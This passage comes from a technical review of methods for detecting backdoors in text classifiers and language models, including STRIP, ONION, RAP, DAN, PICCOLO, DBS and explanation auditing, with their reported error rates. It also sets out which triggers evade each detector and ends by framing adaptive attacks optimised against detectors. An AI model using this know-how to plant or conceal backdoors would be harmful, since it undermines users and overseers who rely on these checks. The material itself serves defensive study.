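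A year later, *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reported much worse results for RAP on backdoored models fine-tuned on SST-2, even though it allowed 5% false rejections. Averaged over five attacks, RAP let through 21.6% of triggered texts when the attacker had planted the backdoor using IMDB film reviews, and 79.1% when the attacker had used Yelp reviews. For one attack designed to survive fine-tuning, it let through 0% with IMDB and 100% with Yelp. RAP therefore looks erratic on fine-tuned models, so a good result on one is weak evidence that it will work on another.

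### Distance from clean texts

A classifier's internal representation of a text may reveal a trigger even if the text's wording and the classifier's prediction look normal. Chen and colleagues' method, DAN, assumes that triggered texts lie far from clean ones in at least one layer of the model. BERT, their main test model, has 12 layers, and each produces an embedding, or vector, for the whole text. Monitors for generative models also read internal states, but to detect a wider range of behaviour.

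For each layer i, the defender runs clean validation texts through the model and records the average vector c for each class j. The defender also estimates the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The distance of a new text x, with vector f(x), is

$$M_i(x)=\min_j\;\big(f_i(x)-c_i^{\,j}\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,\big(f_i(x)-c_i^{\,j}\big)$$

This score is the squared distance from a text to the nearest class average, scaled by how much clean texts normally vary in each direction. Assuming for simplicity that the directions vary independently, a gap of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction where clean texts have a standard deviation of 2, and 400 where the standard deviation is 0.1.

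The layers use different scales, so DAN standardises each distance with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of clean texts at that layer. It then takes the largest:

$$S(x)=\max_i\;\frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Taking the largest value across layers matters because the layer that best separates triggered from clean texts changes with the attack. For a sentence trigger on SST-2, the last layer had an AUC of 0.75, while layer 10 reached 0.999. For the attack designed to survive fine-tuning, the last layer was close to chance, at 0.52, while layer 6 reached 0.99. The detector missed 89% of the sentence-triggered texts when it used only the last layer and 0.3% when it used all 12.

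DAN detects texts that are unusual for the model, whether or not they contain a trigger. Clean texts on an unfamiliar topic could lie far from the validation data, so the false rejection rate may rise when the incoming texts change. DAN would also miss a trigger that leaves representations near the clean ones in every layer. Chen and colleagues tested it only on inserted words and sentences. Its mixed results on He and colleagues' sentence-structure trigger suggest that its assumption is less reliable when the attacker inserts nothing.

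### Setting the threshold

A defender using a method that rejects texts usually chooses an acceptable false rejection rate and sets the threshold from the scores of clean texts. With 2,000 clean texts and a false rejection rate of 1%, for example, the STRIP threshold is the 20th-lowest entropy among them. The false acceptance rate then depends on the attack, and the defender normally cannot measure it.

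Gao and colleagues did have triggered texts and could measure both rates. The table shows their results for STRIP on LSTM classifiers.

| False rejection rate allowed | False acceptance rate, film reviews | False acceptance rate, complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 2.05% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 7.1% | 19.6% |
| 0.5% | 19.9% | 36.9% |

A busy service would want a low false rejection rate. Suppose that 100,000 complaints arrive each day and 20 of them carry a trigger. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP refuses about 1,000 clean complaints and catches 16 triggered ones. At 0.5%, it refuses about 500 clean complaints and misses three or four more triggered ones. The lower rate is better unless one triggered complaint does more harm than about 145 wrong refusals. The case for a low rate gets stronger when fewer complaints carry triggers.

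Low false rejection rates are also hard to set accurately. With 200 clean texts, a limit of 0.5% allows only one false rejection, so one unusual review could move the threshold a long way. Even at 5%, the rate on new texts can miss the target. Chen and colleagues set ONION's threshold for a 5% false rejection rate, but the rate reached 8.8% in one test on Twitter posts, even though these came from the same collection as the validation data. Real traffic changes over time, so a defender would need to recalibrate regularly.

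A false rejection rate may also cover only part of the traffic. Yang et al. and Chen et al. count only clean texts that the model gives the protected label. If 30% of clean texts get that label, a rate of 5% means refusing about 1.5% of all clean texts. A defender who protects every label at the same rate would refuse about 5% of all clean texts.

### Comparisons from 2021 and 2022

In 2021, Yang and colleagues compared STRIP, ONION and RAP on BERT classifiers, with one trigger word or sentence in each triggered text. They set every threshold for a false rejection rate of 1%, and the actual rates on test data were between 0.7% and 1.6%. The IMDB, Yelp and Amazon datasets contain reviews, and the Twitter and Jigsaw datasets contain posts and comments for toxicity detection. The table gives false acceptance rates in per cent.

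| Dataset | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Rare word | 3.9 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| IMDB | Sentence | 27.8 | 99.2 | 1.4 |
| Yelp | Rare word | 31.4 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Yelp | Sentence | 31.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Amazon | Rare word | 5.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | Sentence | 1.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Twitter | Rare word | 10.8 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| Twitter | Sentence | 29.9 | 93.6 | 0.0 |
| Jigsaw | Rare word | 72.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
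| Jigsaw | Sentence | 82.8 | 98.7 | 0.1 |

ONION did well against rare words in reviews but let through nearly every text with a sentence trigger, as expected from its score. It let through more texts with rare-word triggers on Twitter and Jigsaw, at least partly because it deleted insults. Qi and colleagues had reported better results for sentence triggers, including a fall in ASR from 100% to about 37% on news, but they tuned the threshold to preserve accuracy rather than fixing the false rejection rate at 1%. RAP was nearly perfect in these tests. Its worst result, 9.7%, was on Jigsaw, against an attack that changes only the embedding of a rare trigger word.

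In 2022, Chen and colleagues added DAN to the comparison and set the thresholds to give a false rejection rate of 5%. Their averages cover the two attacks in the table and four that plant rare-word triggers in other ways.

| Dataset | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare word | 98.0 | 17.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 91.9 | 100.0 | 43.6 | 0.3 |
| SST-2 | Average of six attacks | 77.4 | 39.5 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
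| IMDB | Rare word | 10.8 | 12.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | Sentence | 45.0 | 81.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | Average of six attacks | 27.2 | 25.1 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Twitter | Rare word | 3.8 | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Twitter | Sentence | 0.1 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Twitter | Average of six attacks | 36.5 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 9.5 |

DAN had the lowest average on all three datasets. It also rejected slightly more clean texts than RAP (about 6% against 5% on SST-2 and Twitter), but the difference is too small to explain its lead. Its worst result on BERT was 30.1%, for the attack on the trigger word's embedding on Twitter. On DeBERTa, a somewhat newer model, it let through 44.9% of the texts with a sentence trigger.

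The 2022 results also show, on real data, the problem with scoring one word at a time, as ONION does. On SST-2, ONION let through 16% to 17% of texts with one rare trigger word, but 41% to 46% of texts from the two attacks that inserted a pair of such words. When ONION deletes one word of the pair, the other still keeps the perplexity high.

The general ranking is more consistent between the two papers than the individual results are. STRIP's false acceptance rate for sentence triggers on IMDB was 27.8% in 2021 and 45.0% in 2022, even though the 2022 test allowed five times as many false rejections. Allowing more false rejections can't by itself raise the false acceptance rate, so the rise must come from the poisoned models, the sampling or STRIP's settings. On Twitter, the rate for sentence triggers fell from 29.9% to less than 0.1%. A single published false acceptance rate therefore poorly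 predicts the rate for a new model, even with the same detector and dataset and a similar trigger.

Each paper also reported that its own new method was the best, and two researchers, Wenkai Yang and Xu Sun, worked on both papers. This isn't improper, but designers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The test of DAN by He and colleagues is useful partly because it came from a different group.

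### Auditing the model's explanations

Instruction-tuned language models can give a reason along with a label, which gives a defender something else to check. In August 2026, Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, proposed a score called Groundedness Drift. The defender asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary comes from the input:

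$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{lex}},\,G_{\text{tfidf}}\}$$

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that occur in the input. G_tfidf compares the summary with each clause of the input and takes the closest match, giving more weight to distinctive words. The assumption is that an ordinary attacker trains the model to change its label but not its explanation, so the summary of a triggered text will be largely unrelated to the text.

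In an invented example, a review calls a film's plot slow and its acting wooden. A working model might answer "negative" and mention a slow plot and wooden acting. All four content words occur in the review, so D is 0. If a trigger makes the model answer "positive" and praise a charming plot and superb acting, only two of the four content words, "plot" and "acting", occur in the review. If G_tfidf is below 0.5, D is then 0.5.

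The method needs only ordinary queries and no access to the weights or probabilities. Liu and Zou calibrate it on 256 clean texts, with a separate threshold for each predicted label. They tested four attacks on two models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Before any audit, Qwen gave the target label to at least 98.7% of triggered texts.

The next table shows the residual ASR, the share of triggered texts that get the target label and also pass the detector. It gives the lowest and highest percentages across the four attacks on Qwen, at a nominal false rejection rate of 5%.

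| Texts | Groundedness Drift | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.0–0.7 | 49.0–100.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 0.0–0.6 | 67.2–99.3 |
| TREC questions | 0.0 | 5.7–100.0 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.3–1.9 | 67.7–98.2 |
| AG News articles | 1.2–50.3 | 26.1–98.6 |

With Groundedness Drift, the residual ASR on Mistral never exceeded 1.4%. The 50.3% on Qwen came from a trigger made of several ordinary words hidden in a natural-sounding sentence. The same attack on the same news articles reached 1.0% on Mistral. The method's effectiveness seems to depend on how the model writes its summaries.

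Liu and Zou also tested two other black-box detectors. BBCaL edits the input step by step and checks whether the label stays stable, and Chain-of-Scrutiny asks the model for its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. Both did poorly. Chain-of-Scrutiny's residual ASR on Qwen was 42% at best and usually above 90%.

BBCaL's result is harder to interpret. It let almost everything through, but so many of its scores were tied at the threshold that it often refused no clean texts, so it didn't use its 5% allowance. On news articles with Qwen, its AUC was between 0.08 and 0.27, which means its score distinguished triggered from clean texts, but in the wrong direction. That suggests the method is a poor match for these models, and a defender who noticed the wrong direction on known triggers could reverse the score.

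An attacker who writes the training data can also write the explanations in it. Liu and Zou tested this on Qwen with news articles, training the model to give a plausible summary alongside the attacker's label. The AUC of the detector Groundedness Drift fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The attack still succeeded 69% to 92% of the time, even when the detector was allowed to reject 10% of clean inputs.

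Unsupported Groundedness is a second check, which takes more computation and runs only on texts that pass the first. It prompts the model to quote the evidence for its label, then to label the article again from the quotes alone, from the text without the quotes, and from separate parts of the text. The score rises when the quotes alone, or separate parts of the article, lead to a different label. It also rises when the label stays the same without the quotes, because this means the quoted evidence wasn't needed. The check reduced the residual attack success rate (ASR) to between 46% and 63% at a 10% false rejection rate, using up to 12 queries per text.

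Even at a 20% false rejection rate, 43% to 51% of the triggered texts got through. The quoted evidence can include the trigger, in which case the quotes alone will produce the attacker's label. The check also relies on the suspect model to verify its own answers. Liu and Zou consider the check too weak for automatic blocking and suggest using it to choose texts for human review.

### What each method needs and assumes

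All of these methods need some clean texts from the task, but they differ a good deal in how much computation they use. For a 200-word review, ONION needs 201 perplexity calculations, and Yang and colleagues estimate that each takes about as much computation as one BERT prediction. The last column of the table combines test results with inferences from how the scores work, especially for sentence structure and style.

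| Method | Assumption | Access needed | Computation per text | Triggers that violate the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Deleting the trigger word makes the text much more fluent | The text and a clean language model | One perplexity calculation per word, plus one | Fluent phrases and sentences, several odd words together, sentence structure, style |
| STRIP | The trigger keeps control when most other words change | Output probabilities and spare clean texts | 20 to 100 extra predictions in published tests | A single word that the replacements can hit, or a structure that they break up |
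| RAP | One calibrated word lowers confidence on clean texts but not on triggered ones | Output probabilities and permission to edit one word's embedding | Two predictions, after a one-time calibration | Triggers with a weak hold on the model, for example after fine-tuning |
| DAN | Triggered texts lie far from clean ones in at least one layer | Internal representations from every layer | One prediction | Triggers that leave representations near clean ones in every layer, including some sentence structures |
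| Groundedness Drift | The trigger changes the label but not the explanation to match | Labels and short summaries | One query | Any trigger that the attacker has trained together with plausible explanations |
| Unsupported Groundedness | The label won't hold up on the quoted evidence or on parts of the text | Labels, exact quotes and repeated queries | Up to 12 queries | Triggers that end up inside the quoted evidence or affect most parts of the text |

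## How detectors that examine models decide

A buyer who must accept or refuse a model before using it has no incoming text to score. Researchers usually assume that the buyer has the weights and a few clean texts, often 20 for each label, but doesn't know the trigger or the target label. The buyer can use the weights to search for a text that behaves like a trigger, a method called trigger inversion. Alternatively, the buyer can compare the model with reference models trained for the purpose, some with backdoors and some without.

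### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion starts with a guess at the target label. The defender picks one label, y, and searches for a text t that makes the model give y to clean texts from other classes. If x ⊕ t is a clean text x with t inserted, and D is the set of clean texts, the search tries to solve

$$t_y=\arg\min_{t}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} L\big(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,y\big)$$

This is the attacker's training problem, except that the defender keeps the weights θ fixed and adjusts the text instead. L is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. If inserting t raises that probability to 0.99 on every text, the average loss is 0.01. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.1.

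The defender repeats the search for every label and keeps the text with the lowest loss. Some text will always have the lowest loss, even on a clean model, so the verdict depends on how low that loss is. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that the search on a backdoored model reaches a much lower loss for the real target label than for any other. They also assume that the lowest loss on a backdoored model is much lower than the lowest loss on a clean one. If both assumptions hold, the defender can set a threshold β and call a model backdoored when its lowest loss falls below β.

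Scanners often also measure the ASR of the text they found, which can disagree with the average loss. Suppose t works on 19 of 20 clean texts, but on the last one the model gives the target label a probability of only 0.0001. The ASR is 95%, but that one failure adds 0.46 to the average loss, which could be enough to push it above β and make the scanner misclassify the model.

Some texts change a clean model's prediction for good reasons. A string of insults will make almost any film review look negative, and a longer string will work better. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *PICCOLO*, point out that a search allowed to return long texts easily finds such strings in clean sentiment models. Yingqi Liu and Guangyu Shen, then at Purdue University, led both papers. When a clean model for the same task is available, both methods avoid words that fool the clean model too. This should also filter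 out natural trojans that both models learned from similar data, but not a shortcut that only the suspect model learned.

A backdoor may affect texts of just one class. The defender then has to guess both that class and the target class. With six labels, there are 30 possible pairs. For models that label names in a text, Guangyu Shen and colleagues ran a short search on every pair and continued searching on the two most promising.

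### Why words make the search hard

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a table. No gradient passes through the lookup, so the defender can't use gradients to adjust the words directly.

The defender could ignore the embedding table and adjust an embedding directly. Liu and Shen's group tried this on a sentiment model from TrojAI whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that flipped all 20 sentences, but using the closest word as the trigger flipped only a quarter of them. BERT has about 30,000 tokens in a space of 768 dimensions. The model was never trained on the points between them, so many of those points can produce the target label without being close to any word that works as a trigger.

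The usual solution is to let each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary:

$$\tilde e=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_j\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}\exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

Here e(c) is the embedding of token c, p is the size of the vocabulary, and w is an adjustable score for each token. The softmax formula on the right turns the scores into positive shares α that add up to 1. The temperature λ controls how evenly the shares are spread. The mixture changes smoothly when a score changes, so the gradient shows which tokens to favour.

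The search can still settle on a mixture of tokens, such as 30% of one, 20% of another and a little of hundreds more. Such a mixture may have a tiny loss, but no attacker could type it. Guangyu Shen and colleagues show this happening on a clean model and a backdoored one. With the default temperature, the loss became extremely small on both, so it did not distinguish the two. A useful search has to end with real words, and PICCOLO and DBS, the method in the 2022 optimisation paper, do this in different ways.

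### PICCOLO

PICCOLO's first change is to search over words instead of tokens. BERT splits the trigger word "immensity" into three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, a token-level method that Liu and colleagues adapted from research on adversarial examples, chose each token separately and arrived at "im", "van" and "duty". These had an attack success rate of 70%, compared with 100% for the real trigger. PICCOLO's mixture covers 7,000 common words, and a fixed table converts each word into its tokens. Raising the share of "immensity" therefore raises all three of its tokens together, and the search found the right word.

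PICCOLO minimises a quantity with up to four parts. The first is the loss for the target label, as in the basic search. The second favours words that change the features the classifier relies on most. The third penalises giving large shares to several words at once, and the optional fourth penalises words that fool a clean model. PICCOLO also lets the shares in a mixture drift from a total of 1 and corrects them only at intervals, which helps the real trigger words stand out.

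PICCOLO then inserts the most likely trigger words into clean texts, one at a time and in pairs. It classifies the model as backdoored if any word or pair has an ASR above 90%. This works for short triggers, but one TrojAI model had a trigger of seven unrelated words, and no single word or pair from it had a high ASR. A set of three did, but one of those words ranked 330th in the search results. The top 330 words form about 5.9 million sets of three, ignoring order.

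PICCOLO's answer to this problem is a test of whether the model is unusually sensitive to a word that the search found, even if the word can't flip the label alone. It has three steps:

1. Insert the word w into half of a set of clean texts and run all of them through the model. Train a simple linear classifier to tell, from the model's embedding of each text, whether w is present. The classifier's weights θ show which dimensions of the embedding register the word.
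2. For each dimension i, vary its value across its normal range while holding the others fixed, and record how far the model's preference for the target label swings. The average swing over many starting points is the importance I of that dimension.
3. Multiply the two lists together, dimension by dimension, and add up the results:

$$d_w=\sum_i \theta_i\,I_i$$

A high score means that the same dimensions respond to the word and determine the label. PICCOLO classifies the model as backdoored if the score exceeds 170. For the model with the seven-word trigger, the most likely word scored 193, while the highest score for a clean model in the same example was 119.

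The argument for this test is that backdoor training resembles training the linear classifier, since both teach a model to give one answer when certain words are present and another when they are not. Liu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could detect whether a random word was present with over 90% accuracy, averaged over 500 words, so the information is easy for a model to use. The link between the two kinds of training remains a hypothesis, and the researchers chose the threshold by experiment. The importance score also counts a dimension equally whether it pushes the model towards the target label or away from it.

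Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored, covering seven architectures and 17 kinds of backdoor. The table shows error rates calculated from their counts for three TrojAI test sets. The first two contain sentiment classifiers, and the third contains models that label names of people, places and so on. They did not run GBDA on the third set.

| Test set | Models | Backdoors missed, PICCOLO | False alarms, PICCOLO | Backdoors missed, GBDA | False alarms, GBDA |
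|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 469 | 19% | 5% | 32% | 19% |
| Round 6 | 480 | 11% | 8% | 31% | 29% |
| Round 7 | 384 | 17% | 3% | – | – |

PICCOLO made more errors in round 5 than in any other sentiment round. The phrase and sentence triggers in round 5 were meaningful, and some were over 30 words long, while the phrases in round 6 were strings of random words. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher error rate to this difference. Their explanation suggests that fluent triggers, which ONION has trouble detecting, are also somewhat harder to recover from a model, although the triggers' length may matter as much as their fluency.

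Another scanner, T-Miner, did far worse. It trains a second language model to alter random word sequences so that the suspect model gives them the target label, then looks for words that the second model keeps inserting. T-Miner needs no clean texts, and it caught 56 of 64 backdoors in the small recurrent models its designers used. On a sample from round 6, it caught only 9 of 100 backdoors. Its accuracy there was still 52% because it labelled nearly every model clean, and half of them were.

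Each part of PICCOLO seems to improve its accuracy. On the round 6 test set, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 81.9% when tokens replaced words, to 76.9% without the sensitivity test, and to 77.6% when an ordinary softmax replaced the looser treatment of shares. Scanning a sentiment model took about five to nine minutes.

### DBS

DBS (dynamic bound-scaling) mixes tokens rather than words, and changes the temperature to turn the mixtures into real tokens. The table shows how much weight three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would each get in one position at different temperatures.

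| Temperature λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At a low temperature, the mixture is almost a real token, but small changes to the scores cause abrupt changes in the loss, and a search that starts there gets stuck on tokens that don't work. At a high temperature, the loss changes smoothly and is low over a wide region around the trigger, but most of that region corresponds to no real text.

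Guangyu Shen and colleagues noticed that the real trigger has a low loss at every temperature, because a token with a share of 1 gives the same embedding whatever temperature produced that share. The search can therefore start at a high temperature and gradually lower it, and the trigger will stay inside the shrinking region of low loss.

The loss also shows when the search has failed. The attacker trained the model until the trigger's loss was very small, so a search that settles on a token with a large loss has not found the trigger. In most optimisation problems, nobody knows how low the minimum is, so it is hard to tell a poor solution from the best one. This signal would be weaker for a lightly trained backdoor, because how small the trigger's loss becomes depends on the training intensity.

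DBS compares the loss with a fixed bound at regular intervals. If the loss is below the bound, DBS halves the temperature. If it is above, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search continues from a different place. For example, the temperature might fall from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, then rise to 1.25 when the loss exceeds the bound. DBS accepts a text only when every position has settled on one token and the loss is still below the bound.

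In this procedure, the changes in temperature reduce false alarms, and the backtracking reduces missed backdoors. The team tested this by removing one part at a time in a smaller experiment, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of three tasks. Without the changes in temperature, DBS detected at least 18 of the 20 backdoored models per task but flagged most of the clean ones, 15 of 20 in one task. Without the backtracking, it flagged at most one clean model per task but detected only 14 to 16 backdoored ones. With both, it detected 17 to 19 backdoored models per task and flagged at most one clean model.

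The main test covered TrojAI rounds 6 to 8. The dataset sizes add up to 1,548 models, though the paper's introduction gives 1,584. The table compares the test-set accuracy of the paper's method with that of three other search methods, all from research on adversarial examples. UAT and ASCC use gradients, while the genetic algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines candidate texts. The genetic algorithm was slow, so the team ran it on only a sample of the models.

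| Test set | DBS | UAT | ASCC | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 6, sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| Round 7, names | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| Round 8, question answering | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% | 66.7% |

The lead over UAT is about seven of 360 models on names but large on the other tasks. DBS also did better than PICCOLO on the round 6 test set, by about 23 of 480 models. The comparison does not include round 5, which has long, meaningful triggers.

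Guangyu Shen and colleagues say that DBS needs no training. That is true of the search, but DBS also needs reference models to set its detection threshold, β. The team used a quarter of each round's training set for this. In round 6 that was only 12 models, and the resulting threshold worked on 480 others. This is encouraging, but those 480 models had the same architectures and came from the same evaluators. A buyer with an unfamiliar model has to find another way to set the threshold.

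If the search has found the real backdoor, the text it recovers should also help to remove that backdoor. The team chose 60 backdoored models and trained them further on some of their original data, inserting the recovered text into a fifth of the examples and keeping the correct labels. The ASR of the attackers' own triggers fell from between 96% and 100% to between 3% and 9%, depending on the task, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The recovered texts therefore probably affected the models in much the same way as the real triggers, even where the wording differed. Further training on clean text alone might have caused part of the fall in ASR.

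### Triggers without fixed wording

Inversion can detect backdoors triggered by a sentence structure, even though there is no fixed string for the search to recover. PICCOLO detected 115 of 120 models with the syntactic trigger from Qi and colleagues' 2021 attack, and wrongly flagged seven of 120 clean models. DBS was 95% accurate on 40 models, some with the same kind of backdoor and some without.

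The attack rewrites sentences to open with a subordinate clause, and such clauses begin in only a few ways. On one film-review dataset, "when you" appeared three times in the clean training texts and 120 times in the poisoned ones. The model learned to react to these openings, so a search over words could find them.

The same happened with an attack that replaces words with synonyms, such as "almost" with "practically", according to a secret pattern. Some of the replacements appeared much more often in the poisoned data than in ordinary text, even though no single substitution is the trigger. PICCOLO caught 113 of 120 of these models and wrongly flagged 13 of 120 clean ones. DBS classified all 40 of its test models correctly.

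DBS worked less well on a backdoor that responds only when every word of a phrase is present. Training a model to respond this way shrinks the region of low loss around the trigger, which made the gap in loss between clean and backdoored models much smaller. Accuracy was 87.5%, with the loss threshold β set to 1 instead of the 0.3 used for syntax and synonyms. The team appears to have chosen these thresholds after seeing the losses for the same 40 models, so all three accuracies are best cases. A threshold of 1 is also very lenient, because it corresponds to a probability of 0.37 for the target label on a typical text. A model with two labels could therefore count as backdoored even though the recovered text doesn't flip most reviews.

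A trigger could vary even more with each input, for instance if another language model rewrites every text in a style that has no characteristic words. The defender can then search the weights instead of the text for a small change that makes the model give one label to a handful of clean texts, and test whether that change has the same effect on other texts. If the model already contains a general mechanism for producing that label, a small change may be enough to activate it for almost any input. In a clean model, a change fitted to a few texts should carry over less well. The defender does not have to describe the trigger with this method, but has no text to inspect afterwards, and a natural shortcut to one label might look much the same.

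### Comparing a model with reference models

A meta-classifier is a classifier whose inputs are other models. Liu and colleagues describe MNTD, the best-known design. The defender trains many small stand-ins, called shadow models, and puts backdoors into half of them with random triggers, such as words from a dictionary. The defender then trains the meta-classifier together with a set of inputs, called queries, chosen so that clean and backdoored shadow models respond to them differently. To examine a new model, the defender runs the queries through it and gives the outputs to the meta-classifier.

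The queries do not have to contain the trigger. Defenders hope that backdoor training changes a model's outputs in a general way that the meta-classifier can learn from many examples. This requires shadow models that resemble the suspect model in task and architecture, with triggers that resemble the attacker's. A defender who trained only on single-word triggers would have little reason to trust the result if the attacker's trigger were a sentence structure.

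Training enough shadow models takes little compute when the models are small. MNTD's designers tested it on text only with single-layer LSTMs. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train a good meta-classifier for large transformers, and report that a few other TrojAI teams did too.

Weight analysis also uses reference models but runs no text through them. It computes statistics from the weights and looks for values that are unusual for a clean model. A useful statistic can't depend on the order of neurons in a layer, because swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the model's behaviour.

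Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available. On large and complex models, the marks of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a backdoor shifts k of a model's N weights by one standard deviation each, and the detector looks at the average of all the weights. The average moves by k/N standard deviations, while random variation in it is about 1/√N, so the strength of the signal is

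$$z=\frac{k/N}{1/\sqrt{N}}=\frac{k}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With k = 10,000, z is 10 for a model with a million weights, which is easy to detect. It is 1 for a model with 100 million weights and 0.1 for one with 10 billion. Real detectors use better statistics than a single average, and a backdoor in a larger model may change more weights. But clean models also differ from one another because of their data and training, which makes detection harder than this calculation implies.

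### TrojAI's text rounds

TrojAI gave its teams reference models in each round, so search-based methods and learned classifiers competed on the same test sets. Liu and colleagues report their own results and the best results from the other teams. The table shows figures for the test set first, then for a second, held-out set. Rounds 5 and 6 covered sentiment, and round 7 covered names.

| Round | AUC, PICCOLO | AUC, best other | Cross-entropy, PICCOLO | Cross-entropy, best other |
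|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.936 / 0.956 | 0.958 / 0.964 | 0.325 / 0.267 | 0.252 / 0.241 |
| 6 | 0.943 / 0.918 | 0.919 / 0.907 | 0.255 / 0.296 | 0.362 / 0.404 |
| 7 | 0.920 / 0.917 | 0.908 / 0.895 | 0.297 / 0.321 | 0.330 / 0.343 |

TrojAI ranked entries by cross-entropy, where lower is better, before it moved to AUC. As far as Liu and colleagues knew, the best entries from other teams relied on classifiers trained on the reference models. Such entries won round 5 but lost the next two. Liu and colleagues explain that many triggers in round 5 appeared in the training, test and held-out sets, so a classifier could learn to recognise particular triggers instead of backdoors in general. The held-out set could not reveal this overfitting because it contained the same triggers.

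The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Round 5 had 1,648 training models and round 6 had only 48, so a learned detector would probably have done worse in round 6 even without any overlap. A defender could fix a shortage by adding reference models, but that would not help against an attacker whose triggers look nothing like the ones in the reference set.

PICCOLO's result in round 5 also benefited from a classifier, which was trained on the importance scores of the embedding's dimensions. The earlier table gives PICCOLO's error rates without this classifier, and those rates are a better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar triggers.

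### High AUC, poor cross-entropy

AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks models. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities. If z is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability that the model has a backdoor, then over N models

$$\mathrm{CE}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_i\ln p_i+(1-z_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Suppose a detector gives every backdoored model a 4% probability of being backdoored and every clean model 2%. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. But the cross-entropy is about 1.6, much worse than the 0.69 from answering 50% every time, because the detector rates every backdoored model as almost certainly clean.

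Overconfidence has a similar effect. The next table shows a detector that gives only a yes or no answer and is right for 90% of clean models and 90% of backdoored ones. Only the confidence it reports changes from row to row.

| Stated confidence | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.69 |

TrojAI's goal for these rounds was a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score of a detector that always answers 50%. The detector in the first row would have met this goal and the other two would not, although all three make the same mistakes. AUC and cross-entropy also diverge in PICCOLO's real results on the test sets, where its AUC was higher in round 5 than in round 7 (0.936 against 0.920) but its cross-entropy was worse (0.325 against 0.297).

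A defender with some reference models can often easily repair a detector's poor cross-entropy by adjusting its probabilities without changing the ranking. But someone who has downloaded just one model has nothing to rank it against, so a trustworthy probability matters more to them.

### Where inversion runs into trouble

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. It takes much more computation than weight analysis. They also found that teams needed substantial extra work to adapt a method from one domain to another, for example from images to text.

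A search can only find words in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 80 backdoored models whose triggers used words from outside its list of 7,000 but within a list of 14,000. It detected 58% of them with the original list and 83% with the longer one. For another 80 models with triggers from a list of 21,000 words, it detected 53% with the original list and 87% with the 21,000-word list. Somewhat surprisingly, PICCOLO detected more than half of the models without having the right words, perhaps because other words share some tokens with the trigger words or have a similar effect on the model. The team's hardware could not handle a list longer than 21,000 words, since a mixture over more words needs more memory.

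The defender also has to choose what length of text to search for. DBS always searches for ten tokens, while PICCOLO looks for individual words and relies on its sensitivity test when a word is only part of a phrase. Neither tries to recover a 30-word sentence exactly. In an image, the defender can start with a large patch and shrink it smoothly. This doesn't work for text, because a sentence can't be shortened smoothly and starting with a long one produces many false alarms.

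Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models, calling traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. They cite the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts or conversational context as triggers. The range of possible targets is also a problem. A defender can check a sentiment classifier with two searches, one for each label, but a backdoor in a model that writes free text could target any sentence.

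## What changes when a trigger is optimised against a detector

In most of the tests so far, the attacker chose a trigger without a particular detector in mind. An adaptive attacker instead tries to make the backdoor score low on one. In general form, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\tau,\,\theta}\; S(\tau,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{ASR}\ge a,\quad \mathrm{CA}\ge c,\quad M\ge m$$

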